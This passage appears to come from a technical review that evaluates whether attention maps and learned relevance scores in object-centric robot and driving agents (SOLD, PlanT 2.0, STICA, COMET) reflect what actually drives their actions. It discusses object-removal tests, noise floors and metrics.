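The measured effect sizes do not carry over to SOLD. The recurrent classifiers had one attention layer with one set of weights, while SOLD's map condenses many sets. A classifier's decision also changes only when a probability crosses a threshold, so the weighted sum behind it can change considerably without affecting the decision, whereas a robot's command is continuous and any shift in the sum may move the arm a little. Counting changed decisions would therefore make no sense for SOLD. A researcher would measure how much the command changes and compare this with the size of change that matters for the task.

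Redundancy in SOLD also comes from the red marker appearing in frame after frame, rather than from different words repeating the same verdict, as in a review. If the actor can get the marker's position from ten earlier slots, deleting the one with the most attention may not change its decision, even though the actor depends on the marker.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would need some adaptation for SOLD. Equal readout weights would prove little if earlier layers had already done the selecting, so the test would have to fix the attention in every layer. For the test with frozen weights, a small network that processes each slot separately could be trained to imitate the actor's commands. Training it to imitate the actor instead of to solve the task would avoid rewarding weights that are merely sensible. Even this version would fail on the odd-one-out tasks, where no single slot holds the answer.

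Atrey and colleagues' findings apply only indirectly to attention maps, because a saliency map records how the output responds to a change in the image, whereas an attention weight is a number inside the computation. Either could be right where the other is wrong. Their method carries over to attention maps better than their results do. In the three-part form, the developers' reading of SOLD's pushing episode is that the old marker is salient, so the actor has learned to recover the goal from memory, and this makes it leave the cube where it is. A researcher could test this by waiting until the cube covers the marker and then changing the marker's position in all the stored slots, without altering the current frame. If the actor recovers the goal from memory, it should start pushing the cube towards the false position. If it only responds to the absence of visible red, it should leave the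 cube alone, however bright the old marker is on the map.

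## Removing objects and measuring the change in the decision

Nobody has yet moved the marker in SOLD's stored slots to see whether the arm follows. In the closest large experiment, which used simulated driving, researchers deleted one road user at a time and measured how much a planner's speed and path changed. The simulator gives this planner a list of objects instead of slots, and each object becomes one token, so the labels on its attention map are correct from the start.

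### A driver that sees only one car

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) is a planning transformer for the driving simulator CARLA. Its input has one token for each nearby vehicle, computed from the vehicle's speed, two coordinates, orientation, length and width. Two more tokens describe the next stretches of the route. An output token gathers information from all of these, and a small recurrent network turns its final state into four positions that the car should reach next. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based expert program with access to the other vehicles' actions.

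Renz and colleagues score each vehicle by summing the output token's attention weights on it over all layers and heads. They test this score indirectly, by having the expert drive while seeing only the vehicle PlanT scores highest at each moment. PlanT processes the scene but does not steer the car. The expert bases its braking on one vehicle at a time, so its driving should suffer little if PlanT's attention is highest on that vehicle. They report the restricted expert's driving score as a percentage of its score when it sees all the traffic.

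The expert reached 29.13% when it could see only the nearest vehicle and 96.82% when it could see only the vehicle that PlanT attended to most. In one scene where two nearby cars were speeding away, PlanT attended to a more distant car that it would have hit without braking. PlanT also made mistakes, sometimes giving the most attention to a car close behind its own and missing the relevant one.

The high score shows that PlanT's attention usually picks out the vehicle that the expert needs to avoid. It doesn't show whether PlanT's own plan depends on that vehicle, because PlanT never drives in this test and would score just as well if its plan didn't depend on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen-weight test had the same limitation.

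For comparison, Renz and colleagues trained PlanCNN, a convolutional network that receives the same objects drawn as an image. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they erased one vehicle at a time and ranked the vehicles by how far the planned positions moved. When the expert could see only the top vehicle from this ranking, it reached 82.83%. This result does not show that attention finds important vehicles better than removal does, because the two rankings come from different networks. If PlanCNN sometimes reacts to the wrong vehicle, a faithful ranking has to put that vehicle first, and the expert may then hit one it cannot see. Erasing vehicles from PlanT's own input would have separated the effect of the method from that of the network.

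### Editing the scene around PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, extended the planner to pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs, emergency vehicles and construction sites, then edited its input to test what it had learned. In one scene, a construction sign and the cones behind it block the lane. When they deleted the cones, PlanT 2.0 ignored the sign and planned to drive on. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. The plan therefore depended much more on whether the cones were present than on where they stood. An attention map that highlighted the construction site in the original scene would have looked reassuring without revealing either problem.

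They also rotated the car itself while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. In four such scenarios, the planned speed jumped once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. The expert had begun to turn only when the road was clear, so PlanT 2.0 learned to treat its own rotation as a sign that it could go. This cue does not belong to any one object, so a map that divides brightness among objects cannot show it.

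### Measuring the effect of each object

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, made such edits systematically. They generated more than 80,000 scenes on two CARLA maps. Each scene was a single frame in which PlanT 2.0 controlled one car and a traffic simulator controlled the others. In every scene, they removed each object in turn, kept everything else the same and ran the planner again.

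PlanT 2.0 produces two kinds of plan. Eight output tokens give the car's future positions at intervals of a quarter of a second, and the third and fourth of these determine its speed. Another 20 output tokens give points on the road ahead, one metre apart, which determine the steering. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measure the change in both. For speed, they take the absolute difference $\Delta v_o$ between the planned speeds with and without object $o$. For steering, they use the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of the two paths:

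$$\mathrm{ADE}_o=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lVert p_i-p_i^{(-o)}\rVert$$

Here $p_i$ is a point on the original path and $p_i^{(-o)}$ the same point after the removal. The relevance of the object is

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

and an object counts as relevant if $R_o>1$.

The two denominators are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 attaches a code to each position in its input list, so reordering the same objects slightly changes the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each floor at the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of them stay below. They attribute a change in the plan to a removed object only if the change exceeds the floor.

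Suppose a slow van drives ahead of the car. PlanT 2.0 plans a speed of 5.0 m/s with the van and 8.0 m/s without it, and removing the van shifts the path by 0.3 m on average. Then $R=\max(3.0/2.0,\ 0.3/1.5)=\max(1.5,\ 0.2)=1.5$, and the van is relevant because of its effect on speed. On a two-lane road, the car might instead overtake the van without changing speed, and the van could then be relevant because of its effect on the path.

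### Deciding which objects attention selects

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared relevance with three attention scores. Last averages the heads of the final layer, Sum adds the weights of all heads and layers as in the original PlanT paper, and Rollout combines the layers the same way as SOLD's maps. For each method, they summed an object's scores over the 22 output tokens that control the car.

This sum has ten times as many terms for steering as for speed, which may put attention at a disadvantage. For example, if each of the two speed tokens gives the car ahead a weight of 0.30 and each of the 20 path tokens gives it 0.02, its total is 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00. A parked car that receives 0.02 from each speed token and 0.05 from each path token has a total of 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04, so it ranks higher, although the speed tokens attend 15 times as much to the car ahead. Relevance treats speed and path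 separately and takes the larger effect. Comparing the speed tokens' attention with $\Delta v$ and the path tokens' attention with ADE would have been fairer.

Attention scores are continuous, so the comparison also needs a rule for which objects count as selected. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez rank the objects from highest to lowest score and divide each score by the next one down. They select every object down to and including the first whose ratio exceeds a threshold $\beta$. If the scores are 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.08, the ratios are 1.14, 3.5 and 1.25. With $\beta=2$, the rule selects the first two objects.

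A low threshold makes the rule select at least one object in nearly every scene, but the rule also tends to stop early. In this example, $\beta=1.1$ puts the cutoff after the first object, so the rule selects only one. With $\beta=4$, no ratio is large enough, so it selects none.

Recall is the share of relevant objects that the rule selects, and precision is the share of selected objects that are relevant. If the relevant objects in the example were the first and the third, $\beta=2$ would give 50% recall and 50% precision.

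### Results by method and type of road

Last did worst on both measures at every threshold, which agrees with Abnar and Zuidema's experiment on verbs. Of the other two methods, Sum had higher recall and Rollout had higher precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that Sum can give a high score to an object that gets strong attention in only a few heads, whereas Rollout favours objects that get attention in many layers.

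The attention maps for both slot-based agents correspond to methods from the driving experiments. SOLD's maps use rollout. Nishimoto and Matsubara average STICA's attention over layers, which gives the same ranking as a sum for a single output token. If the driving results carried over, high attention to an object would be more trustworthy on SOLD's maps, and low attention would be more trustworthy on STICA's.

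Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare road types using Sum only. They report recall at $\beta=1.1$ and precision at $\beta=2.0$, the thresholds at which Sum did best on each measure, so no single threshold produces all the numbers in the table.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
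| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On straight single-lane roads, attention identified the relevant object almost every time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to its tendency to select whatever is directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert that sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front, which is usually the only vehicle that matters on such roads. But attention also tends to select the car in front when that car is pulling away and gives no reason to brake. When the rule selected a single object on these roads, removing that object changed the plan appreciably in only 27.9% of cases.

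Recall for a single relevant object fell to about 85% at intersections. In one example, attention selected a car ahead that was leaving the intersection and missed another that was crossing the planned path. An engineer who used the attention map to explain the car's plan would have attributed it to the wrong vehicle and overlooked the one the car might have hit.

Precision, however, was about twice as high at intersections as on straight roads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out that more vehicles come into conflict at intersections, so a selected object is more likely to be relevant. Precision therefore depends on the traffic as well as on attention. If attention selected the car ahead in 100 scenes on each type of road, and that car mattered in 28 scenes on straight roads and 52 at intersections, precision would be nearly twice as high at intersections without any difference in how attention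 works. Comparing attention with a rule that always selects the car ahead would have shown how much information the attention weights add.

The selection rule may explain the low recall of 48% to 49% for two relevant objects, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez take as evidence that attention struggles to identify several objects at once. With $\beta=1.1$, the rule often selects only one object, and recall cannot exceed 50% when it does. The reported recall is close to what the rule would achieve if it always selected one object and that object was almost always relevant. Attention may have ranked the other relevant object second, just below the cutoff. Their illustration, in which two slow cars block both lanes and the rule selects only the one in the planner's lane, has the same ambiguity. They could resolve it by counting how often the two highest-ranked objects are the two relevant ones.

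Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how clearly each measure separates relevant objects from the rest. They used only scenes where all three methods had found every relevant object, and divided each such object's score by the average score of the others. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as large for relevance as for attention. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because an object that does not affect the decision has a relevance near zero, while softmax attention always gives it some weight. For example, a relevance of 1.5 against an average of 0.05 is a ratio of 30, and an attention score of 0.40 against 0.10 is a ratio of 4, but both rank the same object first. The result is a good reason not to assume that an object with twice the attention has twice the influence, but it is not evidence that attention ranks the objects incorrectly.

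### What single removals miss

The comparison treats removal as the truth about what the plan depends on, but removing one object at a time can miss objects that matter. Suppose two pedestrians cross side by side and the car plans to stop. If either one disappears, the car still has to stop for the other, so both have a relevance of zero. If both disappear, the planned speed rises from 0 to 8 m/s, which gives the pair a relevance of 4. Attention to the pedestrians would count as two false positives in the study, although they are the reason the car stops. Cases like this could explain some of the low precision, but measuring how much would require removing pairs of objects.

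The noise floors hide small effects. An object still counts as irrelevant if removing it changes the planned speed by 1.9 m/s (almost 7 km/h) or shifts the path by 1.4 m. Attention that correctly reflected such an influence would again be counted as a mistake. Because the noise comes from the order of the list, averaging the plan over 16 random orders, with and without the object, would reduce the random variation to roughly a quarter and lower the floor for speed to about 0.5 m/s.

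Noise can also make harmless objects look relevant. About 1% of reorderings exceed the floor for speed, and about 1% exceed the floor for path. Removing an object moves all later objects up one place in the list. If this disturbed the plan as much as a full reordering, an average of up to 0.4 objects would be wrongly counted as relevant in a scene with 20 harmless objects. Attention would usually miss these objects, so its measured recall would be too low.

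Despite these problems, the study is the most direct evidence available on attention over object tokens. The threshold is unlikely to explain the failures at intersections, because even at the best threshold for recall, recall for one relevant object was well below its level on simple roads. Attention also did better than the paper's title suggests. When exactly one object mattered, attention found it at least 85% of the time on every type of road, though it was much less reliable at showing that a highlighted object mattered.

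### From given boxes to learned slots

These results may not hold for SOLD or STICA. A token in PlanT 2.0 starts out with the position, size, orientation and speed of one object, whereas a slot may hold only part of an object or traces of several. Slots therefore add a possible source of error that the driving study could not detect. PlanT 2.0 also plans from a single frame, while SOLD's actor can use information about the same object from many frames.

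The training differs too, so it is hard to predict whether slot-based agents would do better or worse. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez trace the focus on the car ahead to the expert that PlanT 2.0 imitates. SOLD has no expert and learns from predicted rewards, so there is no reason to expect that habit in it, though it may develop others. Gerstenecker and colleagues leave open how well their findings transfer to planners that work from sensors, but they expect many to transfer within CARLA because most of the faults came from the training data and the expert.

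Robots that see through cameras can also attend to an object in one place and reach for it in another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested policies that receive images and a written instruction by moving one object away from its position in training. In π0.5, attention from the object's name shifted to the new position, and after fine-tuning it reached 6.4 times the average over the image. The arm still mostly went to the old position. These weights connect words to parts of an image and are not readout weights, but the result shows why a test has to measure the robot's command and not just whether attention moves.

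### Three ways to remove an object from SOLD

Neither Mosbach and colleagues nor Nishimoto and Matsubara report a test that removes objects, and nobody appears to have published one for a slot-based agent since. STICA's ablation study removes parts of the agent, such as its causality scores, and retrains it. This shows whether a part helps the agent learn, but not which object a given action depends on. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) use similar scores in a newer agent, COMET, and caution that these are learned relevance weights, not independently identified causal effects.

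The test would be cheap to run on SOLD. A researcher would take a trained actor and a recorded episode, choose a time step, and compute the mean $\mu$ of the actor's command with all objects present and the mean $\mu_{-j}$ with object $j$ removed. The effect of the object is

$$E_j=\lVert\mu-\mu_{-j}\rVert$$

Using the mean avoids differences caused only by the actor's random sampling of commands. In the reaching and pushing tasks, the robot ignores the fourth number, which controls the gripper, so the comparison should include only the three numbers for direction.

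The simplest way to remove an object is to mask its slot, so that no token in any layer can attend to it. The mask has to cover every time step, because if the red marker remained in one earlier frame, the actor could still use its position. Masked tokens keep their places in the sequence, so ALiBi's penalties for the other tokens stay the same.

Masking has two drawbacks. First, the remaining weights increase and the actor has never received a scene with a missing slot, so its command may change merely because the input is unfamiliar. Second, other slots may still contain traces of the object. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) reports a related problem in a test that used slots from photographs to retrieve the matching objects. Without the object's surroundings, retrieval accuracy fell to 42.5% of its level with the full image, so the slots had relied heavily on context. Masking therefore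 measures the effect of a slot, which is the right quantity to compare with a readout weight but may differ from the effect of the object.

Replacing the slot with an empty one gives the actor a more familiar input, because SAVi leaves slots empty when a scene has few objects and the actor has seen them in training. The researcher could copy an empty slot from the same episode, frame by frame. But an empty slot may still affect the decision. It may act as an attention sink, and SAVi's learned starting values may give different empty slots different contents. Repeating the test with several empty slots would show how much the result depends on which one is used. As with masking, traces of the object would remain in other slots.

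A developer could also make missing slots familiar through training. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) trains a world model with whole slots masked. Nazirjonov and colleagues tested how this affects planning with a robot arm and a cube. Without a measurement of the robot's own state, the success rate was 70.0% with one masked slot and 72.7% with none, a difference within the margin of error. On their PushT task, masking without that measurement made planning worse. SOLD's actor would need this training too, which would produce a different agent from the one whose map needs explaining.

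The third option is to remove the object from the simulator, render every frame again with the robot's recorded movements, and encode the new frames. This also removes the object's shadow and its traces in other slots. The encoding has to start from the first frame, because SAVi builds each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. The same would apply to COMET, which also starts from the previous frame's slots.

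Removing an object may change how the encoder divides the rest of the scene into slots. When a distractor disappears, the encoder might use the free slot for a second part of the robot, and this could change the command. The researcher should therefore match the slots from before and after the removal, for example by the overlap of their masks, and check whether the other objects' slots have stayed the same. If the cube's slot has changed, part of the distractor's measured effect may come from the altered description of the cube.

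Rendering the scene again without an object can also produce an impossible scene. Without the green cube, the images would show an arm pushing nothing, and without the red marker the task would have no goal. Similarly, in an odd-one-out task with two red blocks and a blue one, removing a red block leaves two blocks of different colours and no correct answer. Scenes with five objects would avoid this, since removing one of four red blocks would still leave the blue one as the odd one out.

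For objects that the task requires, changing their position makes more sense than removing them. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this in a robot policy with interchange interventions, which copy internal states from a run on one scene into a run on another. If the copied states encode the first scene's layout, the arm should reach for the requested object's position in that scene. With SOLD, a researcher could render the episode again with the marker 10 cm to the left and copy only the marker's slots into the original run. The actor would then receive only familiar kinds of slots, and the researcher could predict a specific change, since an actor that depends on the marker should push further to the left. Traces of the old position in other slots could still weaken the effect.

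### Controls and comparison with the map

A change in the command means little unless we know how much any disturbance would change it. *See like a Robot* (2026) provides a good example of a control for this, using a robot policy that receives the three-dimensional coordinates of each pixel. Masking the coordinates of the robot and the target object lowered success on eight pick-and-place tasks. Masks of equal size lowered it less, with success rates of 51.5% when the mask was shifted to an irrelevant place and 52.5% when it was scattered over random pixels. The equivalent control for SOLD is to remove a randomly chosen slot by the same method. Removing an empty slot also helps, because any change in the command must then come from the removal method and not from a missing object.

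The test also needs its own noise floor, a measure of how much the decision varies when the scene has not meaningfully changed. SOLD's encoder starts from learned values, so encoding the same frames twice should give the same slots. Rendering the scene with a trivial difference, such as a slightly brighter lamp, and measuring how much the command changes would give a better estimate. STICA's encoder draws each slot's contents at random from 16 probability distributions, so encoding one image many times would measure the variation in the action directly.

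STICA would be easier to test in other respects. Its policy takes only the current frame as input, so there is no history to mask, and the slots it assigns to the horizon provide a natural control. But Nishimoto and Matsubara show an object moving from one slot to another after another object disappears from view, so anyone testing several frames would have to track the object across slots.

Removing slots in pairs would reveal objects that can substitute for each other. Eight slots form 28 pairs, so testing every single slot and every pair takes 36 further runs of a small network for each decision. If removing either of two slots alone changes the command by no more than the noise, but removing both changes it by more, an attention map that highlights both may be right even though the single removals had no clear effect. For the same reason, when the encoder splits the robot over several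 slots, the researcher should remove those slots together.

To compare the effects with SOLD's map, the researcher would sum each slot's rollout weights over all frames and check whether the slots with the largest sums also have the largest effects. Reporting how often the top one or two slots are the same in both rankings would avoid the problem with $\beta$. Repeating the comparison with a simple alternative, such as ranking objects by their distance from the gripper, would show whether attention adds anything a viewer could not guess from the image. The sample should include failed episodes, since engineers most want to explain those.

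Repeating the test throughout an episode would also check whether the actor still uses the old marker after the cube has covered it. While the arm is still pushing, removing or moving the marker should change the command if the actor uses the marker to aim. If the effect then fell to the level of noise by step 21 while the marker stayed bright in the attention map, the attention would be a leftover from the push. If the effect remained, the actor would still be using the marker's position, as Mosbach and colleagues believe.

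## Agents trained with a relevance score for each slot

A removal test is run after training to measure how much an object matters. STICA, which Nishimoto and Matsubara first presented in November 2025, estimates this during training and uses the estimate to choose its actions. Its policy and value networks give every slot a causality score between 0 and 1 and scale their attention to the slot according to that score. If the scores were faithful, a developer could use them to see which objects an action depends on without removing any.

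Nishimoto and Matsubara use "causality" to mean a dependency between tokens, "not in the context of causal inference". A small network computes each score from the contents of one slot. The scores have no labels or training objective of their own, so training changes them only through their effect on the actor and critic.

### From scores to attention factors

STICA sorts tokens into three groups: the output token, causal objects and non-causal objects. A fixed matrix $G$ states which group may influence which, with one row for each group that receives influence and one column for each group that exerts it. A second matrix $W$ states how far each token belongs to each group. With two slots, whose scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the matrices are

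$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&p_1&1-p_1\\0&p_2&1-p_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The networks do not learn $G$. They learn only the scores, which divide the slots between the two groups of objects.

The product $WGW^\top$ contains one factor for each pair of tokens. To find the factors for the output token, multiply its row of $W$, (1, 0, 0), by $G$, which gives (1, 1, 0). The dot product of this with the row of slot $k$, $(0, p_k, 1-p_k)$, is $p_k$. For slot $i$, multiplication by $G$ leaves the row $(0, p_i, 1-p_i)$ unchanged, and its dot product with the row of slot $j$ gives the second factor:

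$$F_{\text{out},k}=p_k,\qquad F_{i,j}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

The output token attends to itself with a factor of 1, and the slots cannot attend to it because that factor is 0. If the scores were independent probabilities of being a causal object, $F_{i,j}$ would be the probability that two different slots, $i$ and $j$, belong to the same group.

Every attention layer computes softmax weights, multiplies them by these factors, and rescales each row to sum to one.

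Suppose an agent has to press a green button while a purple cube moves about nearby. The button's slot has a score of 0.9 and the cube's slot 0.1. With the output token first, the button second and the cube third, the factors are

$$WGW^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.1\\0&0.82&0.18\\0&0.18&0.82\end{pmatrix}$$

The output token attends to the cube with a factor of only 0.1, but the button's token attends to it with a factor of 0.18, so after the first layer the button's token may contain information about where the cube is. The output token attends to the button's token with a factor of 0.9. The agent could therefore steer around the cube even though the cube's score is low.

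### How much can arrive indirectly

STICA's policy network has ten layers, so the effect of this indirect route can accumulate. Attention rollout gives a rough estimate of it. If the softmax weights are the same in every layer, the cube's share of the rollout weight on the two slots is 10% after one layer, 14% after two and 38% after ten. STICA's attention maps would not show this increase, because they average the output token's weights over the layers. In this example, the button would be nine times as bright as the cube in every layer, and therefore in the average.

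The indirect route carries less information as the scores approach 0 and 1. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the cube's share after ten layers is 7%. The route carries nothing only if every score is exactly 0 or 1. If the cube's score were 0 and the button's 0.9, information from the cube would still reach the button's slot with a factor of 0.1. It would therefore help to know how close STICA's scores are to 0 and 1, but Nishimoto and Matsubara publish pictures of the attention weights, not the scores.

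A low score doesn't prevent the output token from attending strongly to a slot directly, either. Let $s_k$ be the attention score of slot $k$ before the softmax. After multiplication and rescaling, the output token's weight on the slot is

$$a_k=\frac{p_k\,e^{s_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_k+\ln p_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+\ln p_j}}$$

where the sum includes the output token itself, with $p=1$. Scaling by $p_k$ is thus the same as adding $\ln p_k$ to the attention score, much as ALiBi subtracts a penalty for age. The cube's penalty is 2.2 larger than the button's. Any head whose queries and keys favour the cube by 2.2 will give both the same weight. Training could produce such a head, although nothing suggests that it commonly does.

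### Results on Safety Gym

Nishimoto and Matsubara tested STICA on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot moves through a room that it sees from its own viewpoint. The robot has to reach a green cylinder in the four Goal tasks and press the green button among yellow ones in the four Button tasks. The rest of the room stays the same when the target changes. The tasks also vary in the type of robot and the number of objects.

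STICA's mean return over the eight tasks was 12.38, compared with 10.20 for DreamerV3 and 8.39 for TWM, the transformer-based agent that STICA extends. (Nishimoto and Matsubara print 11.90 for STICA in the conference version, but the eight task scores in that row average 12.38.) Each result is an average of three training runs.

| Agent | Four Goal tasks | Four Button tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
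| STICA | 15.7 | 9.1 | 12.38 |
| DreamerV3 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 10.20 |
| TWM | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.39 |

DreamerV3 was slightly better on the Goal tasks, mainly because it scored 19.13 on the simplest one, where STICA scored 13.63. STICA's advantage over DreamerV3 comes entirely from the Button tasks, where its average was more than twice as high. This fits the purpose of the relevance scores. A button's slot contains its colour, which is enough to tell the target from the other buttons, so a network that sees one slot at a time can learn to give the green button a high score.

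However, STICA also differs from DreamerV3 in its slots, its world model and its policy network, so the comparison does not show how much the scores contributed.

Nishimoto and Matsubara measure only the return, not the safety violations that Safety Gym also counts. Some rooms contain blue circles that the robot can pass through. An agent trained only on the return has little reason to avoid them, so a faithful map of this agent might leave them dark. A safety engineer who took the dark circles for an error would be judging the agent by a goal it wasn't trained on.

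### What happened without the scores

To measure what each part of STICA contributes, Nishimoto and Matsubara trained reduced versions on two of the Button tasks and compared their learning curves. Removing the causality scores lowered performance substantially, while removing the separate background vector had a modest effect. A version that used slots only in the world model, without a transformer for the policy and value, did only marginally better than TWM. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the policy and value networks use the slots to act, at least on these two tasks. There is no such comparison for the Goal tasks, where STICA also scored higher than TWM.

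These ablations are good evidence that the mechanism affects learning, but they do not show that the scores rank objects by their effect on the action. Suppose the true effects of the button, the cube and a yellow button on the robot's steering are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, while their scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The scores would help the agent find the button, and removing the mechanism would hurt performance, but anyone who read the scores as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the cube affects the steering less than the yellow button does.

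Besides changing which slots get attention, the mechanism stops the slots from reading the output token and gives the networks extra parameters, and either change could affect learning. A useful control would be to train STICA with every score fixed at 0.5. The factors between slots would then all be 0.5 and would cancel in the rescaling, but the slots would still be unable to read the output token. If this version learned as slowly as the version without causal attention, the gain would have to come from the learned scores. Even that would show only that scoring slots is useful, because helpful scores could still rank some objects in the wrong order.

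### The maps of each version

Nishimoto and Matsubara drew attention maps for the full agent and two reduced versions. In the full agent, the value network attends almost only to the target, while the policy network attends mostly to the target and somewhat to other objects. This difference makes sense, since choosing an action depends on what is in the way. Both networks spread their attention over many objects in the version without the scores, and much of the attention goes to the background in the version without the background vector. The appendix adds maps for randomly chosen observations, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a few favorable examples.

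Nishimoto and Matsubara conclude that causal attention and background removal let STICA attend selectively to the objects that matter for the task. This is convincing as a description of the weights, but part of the contrast between slots comes from scaling the weights by the relevance scores. Suppose a policy network's softmax weights are equal for five slots, one with a relevance score of 0.9 and four with 0.1. After the weights are scaled by these scores, the first slot has 69% of the weight on slots and each of the others has 8%. Without the scores, each would have 20%. The map becomes much sharper although the queries and keys have not changed, so its sharpness is not separate evidence that the agent depends on fewer objects.

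A more diffuse map may be just as faithful. The version without scores performs worse, perhaps partly because irrelevant objects disturb its decisions. If so, its diffuse map would accurately show the influence of those objects.

According to Nishimoto and Matsubara, the full agent ignores the spare slots that represent the horizon. The maps show that the output token pays little attention to these slots. But if a horizon slot had a score of 0.1, the button's slot could still attend to it with a factor of 0.18, as with the cube in the earlier example.

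### COMET scores slots after mixing them

COMET (Vakhitov et al., June 2026) uses the same matrices in an agent that plans by tree search. The main difference for interpreting the scores is where mixing happens.

| | STICA | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers that mix slots before scoring | none | 2 |
| Input to each score | the slot itself | a token that may contain information about other slots and earlier frames |
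| Layers in the policy or value network | 10 | 1 |
| Main way a low-scoring object can still matter | through other slots in later layers | through other tokens before scoring |

COMET's policy network has a single layer and uses only the final state of its output token. Changes to the slots' own tokens in that layer do not affect the action, so the factors between slots have no effect and only $p_k$ matters. COMET's policy network therefore lacks the indirect route found in STICA's ten layers. But the two earlier layers let every slot attend to all the others, including those from previous frames. When COMET scores the button's token, that token could already contain the cube's position, and a low score for the cube's token would not block that information.

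Scoring mixed tokens does have the advantage that the scores can reflect comparisons between objects. In an odd-one-out task, a blue square is the target among red squares but not in a scene with several blue squares and one red one. A network that receives only the blue square's slot must give the square the same score in both scenes. COMET can score it differently because the square's token may contain the result of a comparison with the other objects, but this also makes the score harder to attribute to a single object. Nishimoto and Matsubara left two such comparison tasks out of their experiments, explaining that the tasks do not match the motivation for causal attention. Vakhitov and colleagues included both, and COMET learned faster and performed better on them than the agents they compared it with.

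### COMET's scores by task

Vakhitov and colleagues published example episodes with every slot's score and described what they saw in most of them. In Object Goal, the agent has to reach a blue square. In Object Comparison, it has to find the object that differs in colour or shape. In Property Comparison, the other objects share one of these properties with the target. Defend the Line is a shooting game.

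| Task | Scores in the value network | Scores in the policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal | agent highest throughout | agent highest at most steps |
| Object Interaction | agent and target mostly high, but a background object higher near the end | no pattern described |
| Object Comparison | target highest at most steps | target highest at most steps |
| Property Comparison | wrong for agent and target, according to Vakhitov and colleagues | target highest at most steps |
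| Object Reaching | no pattern described | target and parts of the agent highest |
| Block Lifting | target and agent highest at most steps | target and agent highest at most steps |
| Cube Pushing | target and agent highest at most steps | target and agent highest at most steps |
| Defend the Line | all objects high, and a background object too | all objects high, and a background object too |

The policy network's scores mostly match what a person would expect. Vakhitov and colleagues call some scores incorrect because they fall on background objects, but they did not remove those objects to see whether the output changed. If the value estimate does depend on a background slot, a high score for that slot accurately describes the network, even if the dependence is a flaw.

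In Object Interaction, where the agent pushes a block to a goal, the "background" label may be wrong. Vakhitov and colleagues note that the encoder's slots became inconsistent near the end of an episode, when objects were close together. The high score for the "background" object also appeared near the end. The slot may have held part of the block or the goal by then, which would make the high score reasonable. We can't tell from the pictures whether it did.

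On Property Comparison, COMET did better than its competitors, even though Vakhitov and colleagues judged the value network's scores to be wrong in the episode they show. Either good performance on this task does not need well-ordered scores, or the expected order was not the right one for the network. The policy network's scores looked better and may have been enough. COMET's success is therefore weak evidence that its scores are right, and it is hard to conclude more from only one episode per network.

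Vakhitov and colleagues explain that most objects in Defend the Line are relevant. When every slot has a high score, the scores have little effect on attention, since equal factors cancel among the slots. If every slot had a score of 0.9, the division of attention between monsters would depend entirely on the queries and keys, and the scores would not show a viewer which monster the agent was about to shoot.

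Early in training, COMET had a higher mean normalized score across eight tasks than the other agents. It scored about the same as them on Object Interaction and Defend the Line, and only moderately on the two robot tasks, Block Lifting and Cube Pushing. Vakhitov and colleagues suggest that pushing in Object Interaction involves longer causal chains than the attention mechanism captures. The policy network's single attention layer supports this explanation, because it cannot follow a chain from the agent through the block to the goal, so the layers before the policy network have to work out that chain.

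The COMET paper reports no version of the agent without the relevance scores, so the evidence that the scoring itself improves performance still comes from STICA's two Button tasks.

### The case for building relevance in

Causality scores have an advantage over a heat map that researchers compute after training, because the agent uses the scores. A score affects the attention weights, which affect the action, so training adjusts the score. A separate explanation model could produce convincing scores that have no connection to the agent's decision. Each slot also gets only one causality score, whereas STICA's ten layers of four heads produce 40 sets of readout weights that researchers have to combine.

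Readout weights are also part of the computation, but that did not guarantee that large weights had large effects. A slot with a score of 0.9 can have a value vector that contributes almost nothing. The score also leaves out the part of the attention that comes from queries and keys. In COMET's single layer, a slot with a score of 0.1 and an attention score of 2.2 gets almost the same weight as one with a score of 0.9 and an attention score of 0. Two networks could therefore compute the same action but have very different causality scores. Showing the rescaled weights next to the scores would at least reveal such cases.

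For the same reason, reading a score as a probability is misleading, although both papers describe it as one. Training does not ensure that nine out of ten slots with a score of 0.9 are relevant. Elsewhere, Vakhitov and colleagues more carefully call the scores "learned object-relevance weights rather than independently identified causal effects". Nishimoto and Matsubara make a similar reservation about the word "causality", but they also say their maps show "human-interpretable causal influences", a phrase that on its own will lead readers to expect more than the method provides.

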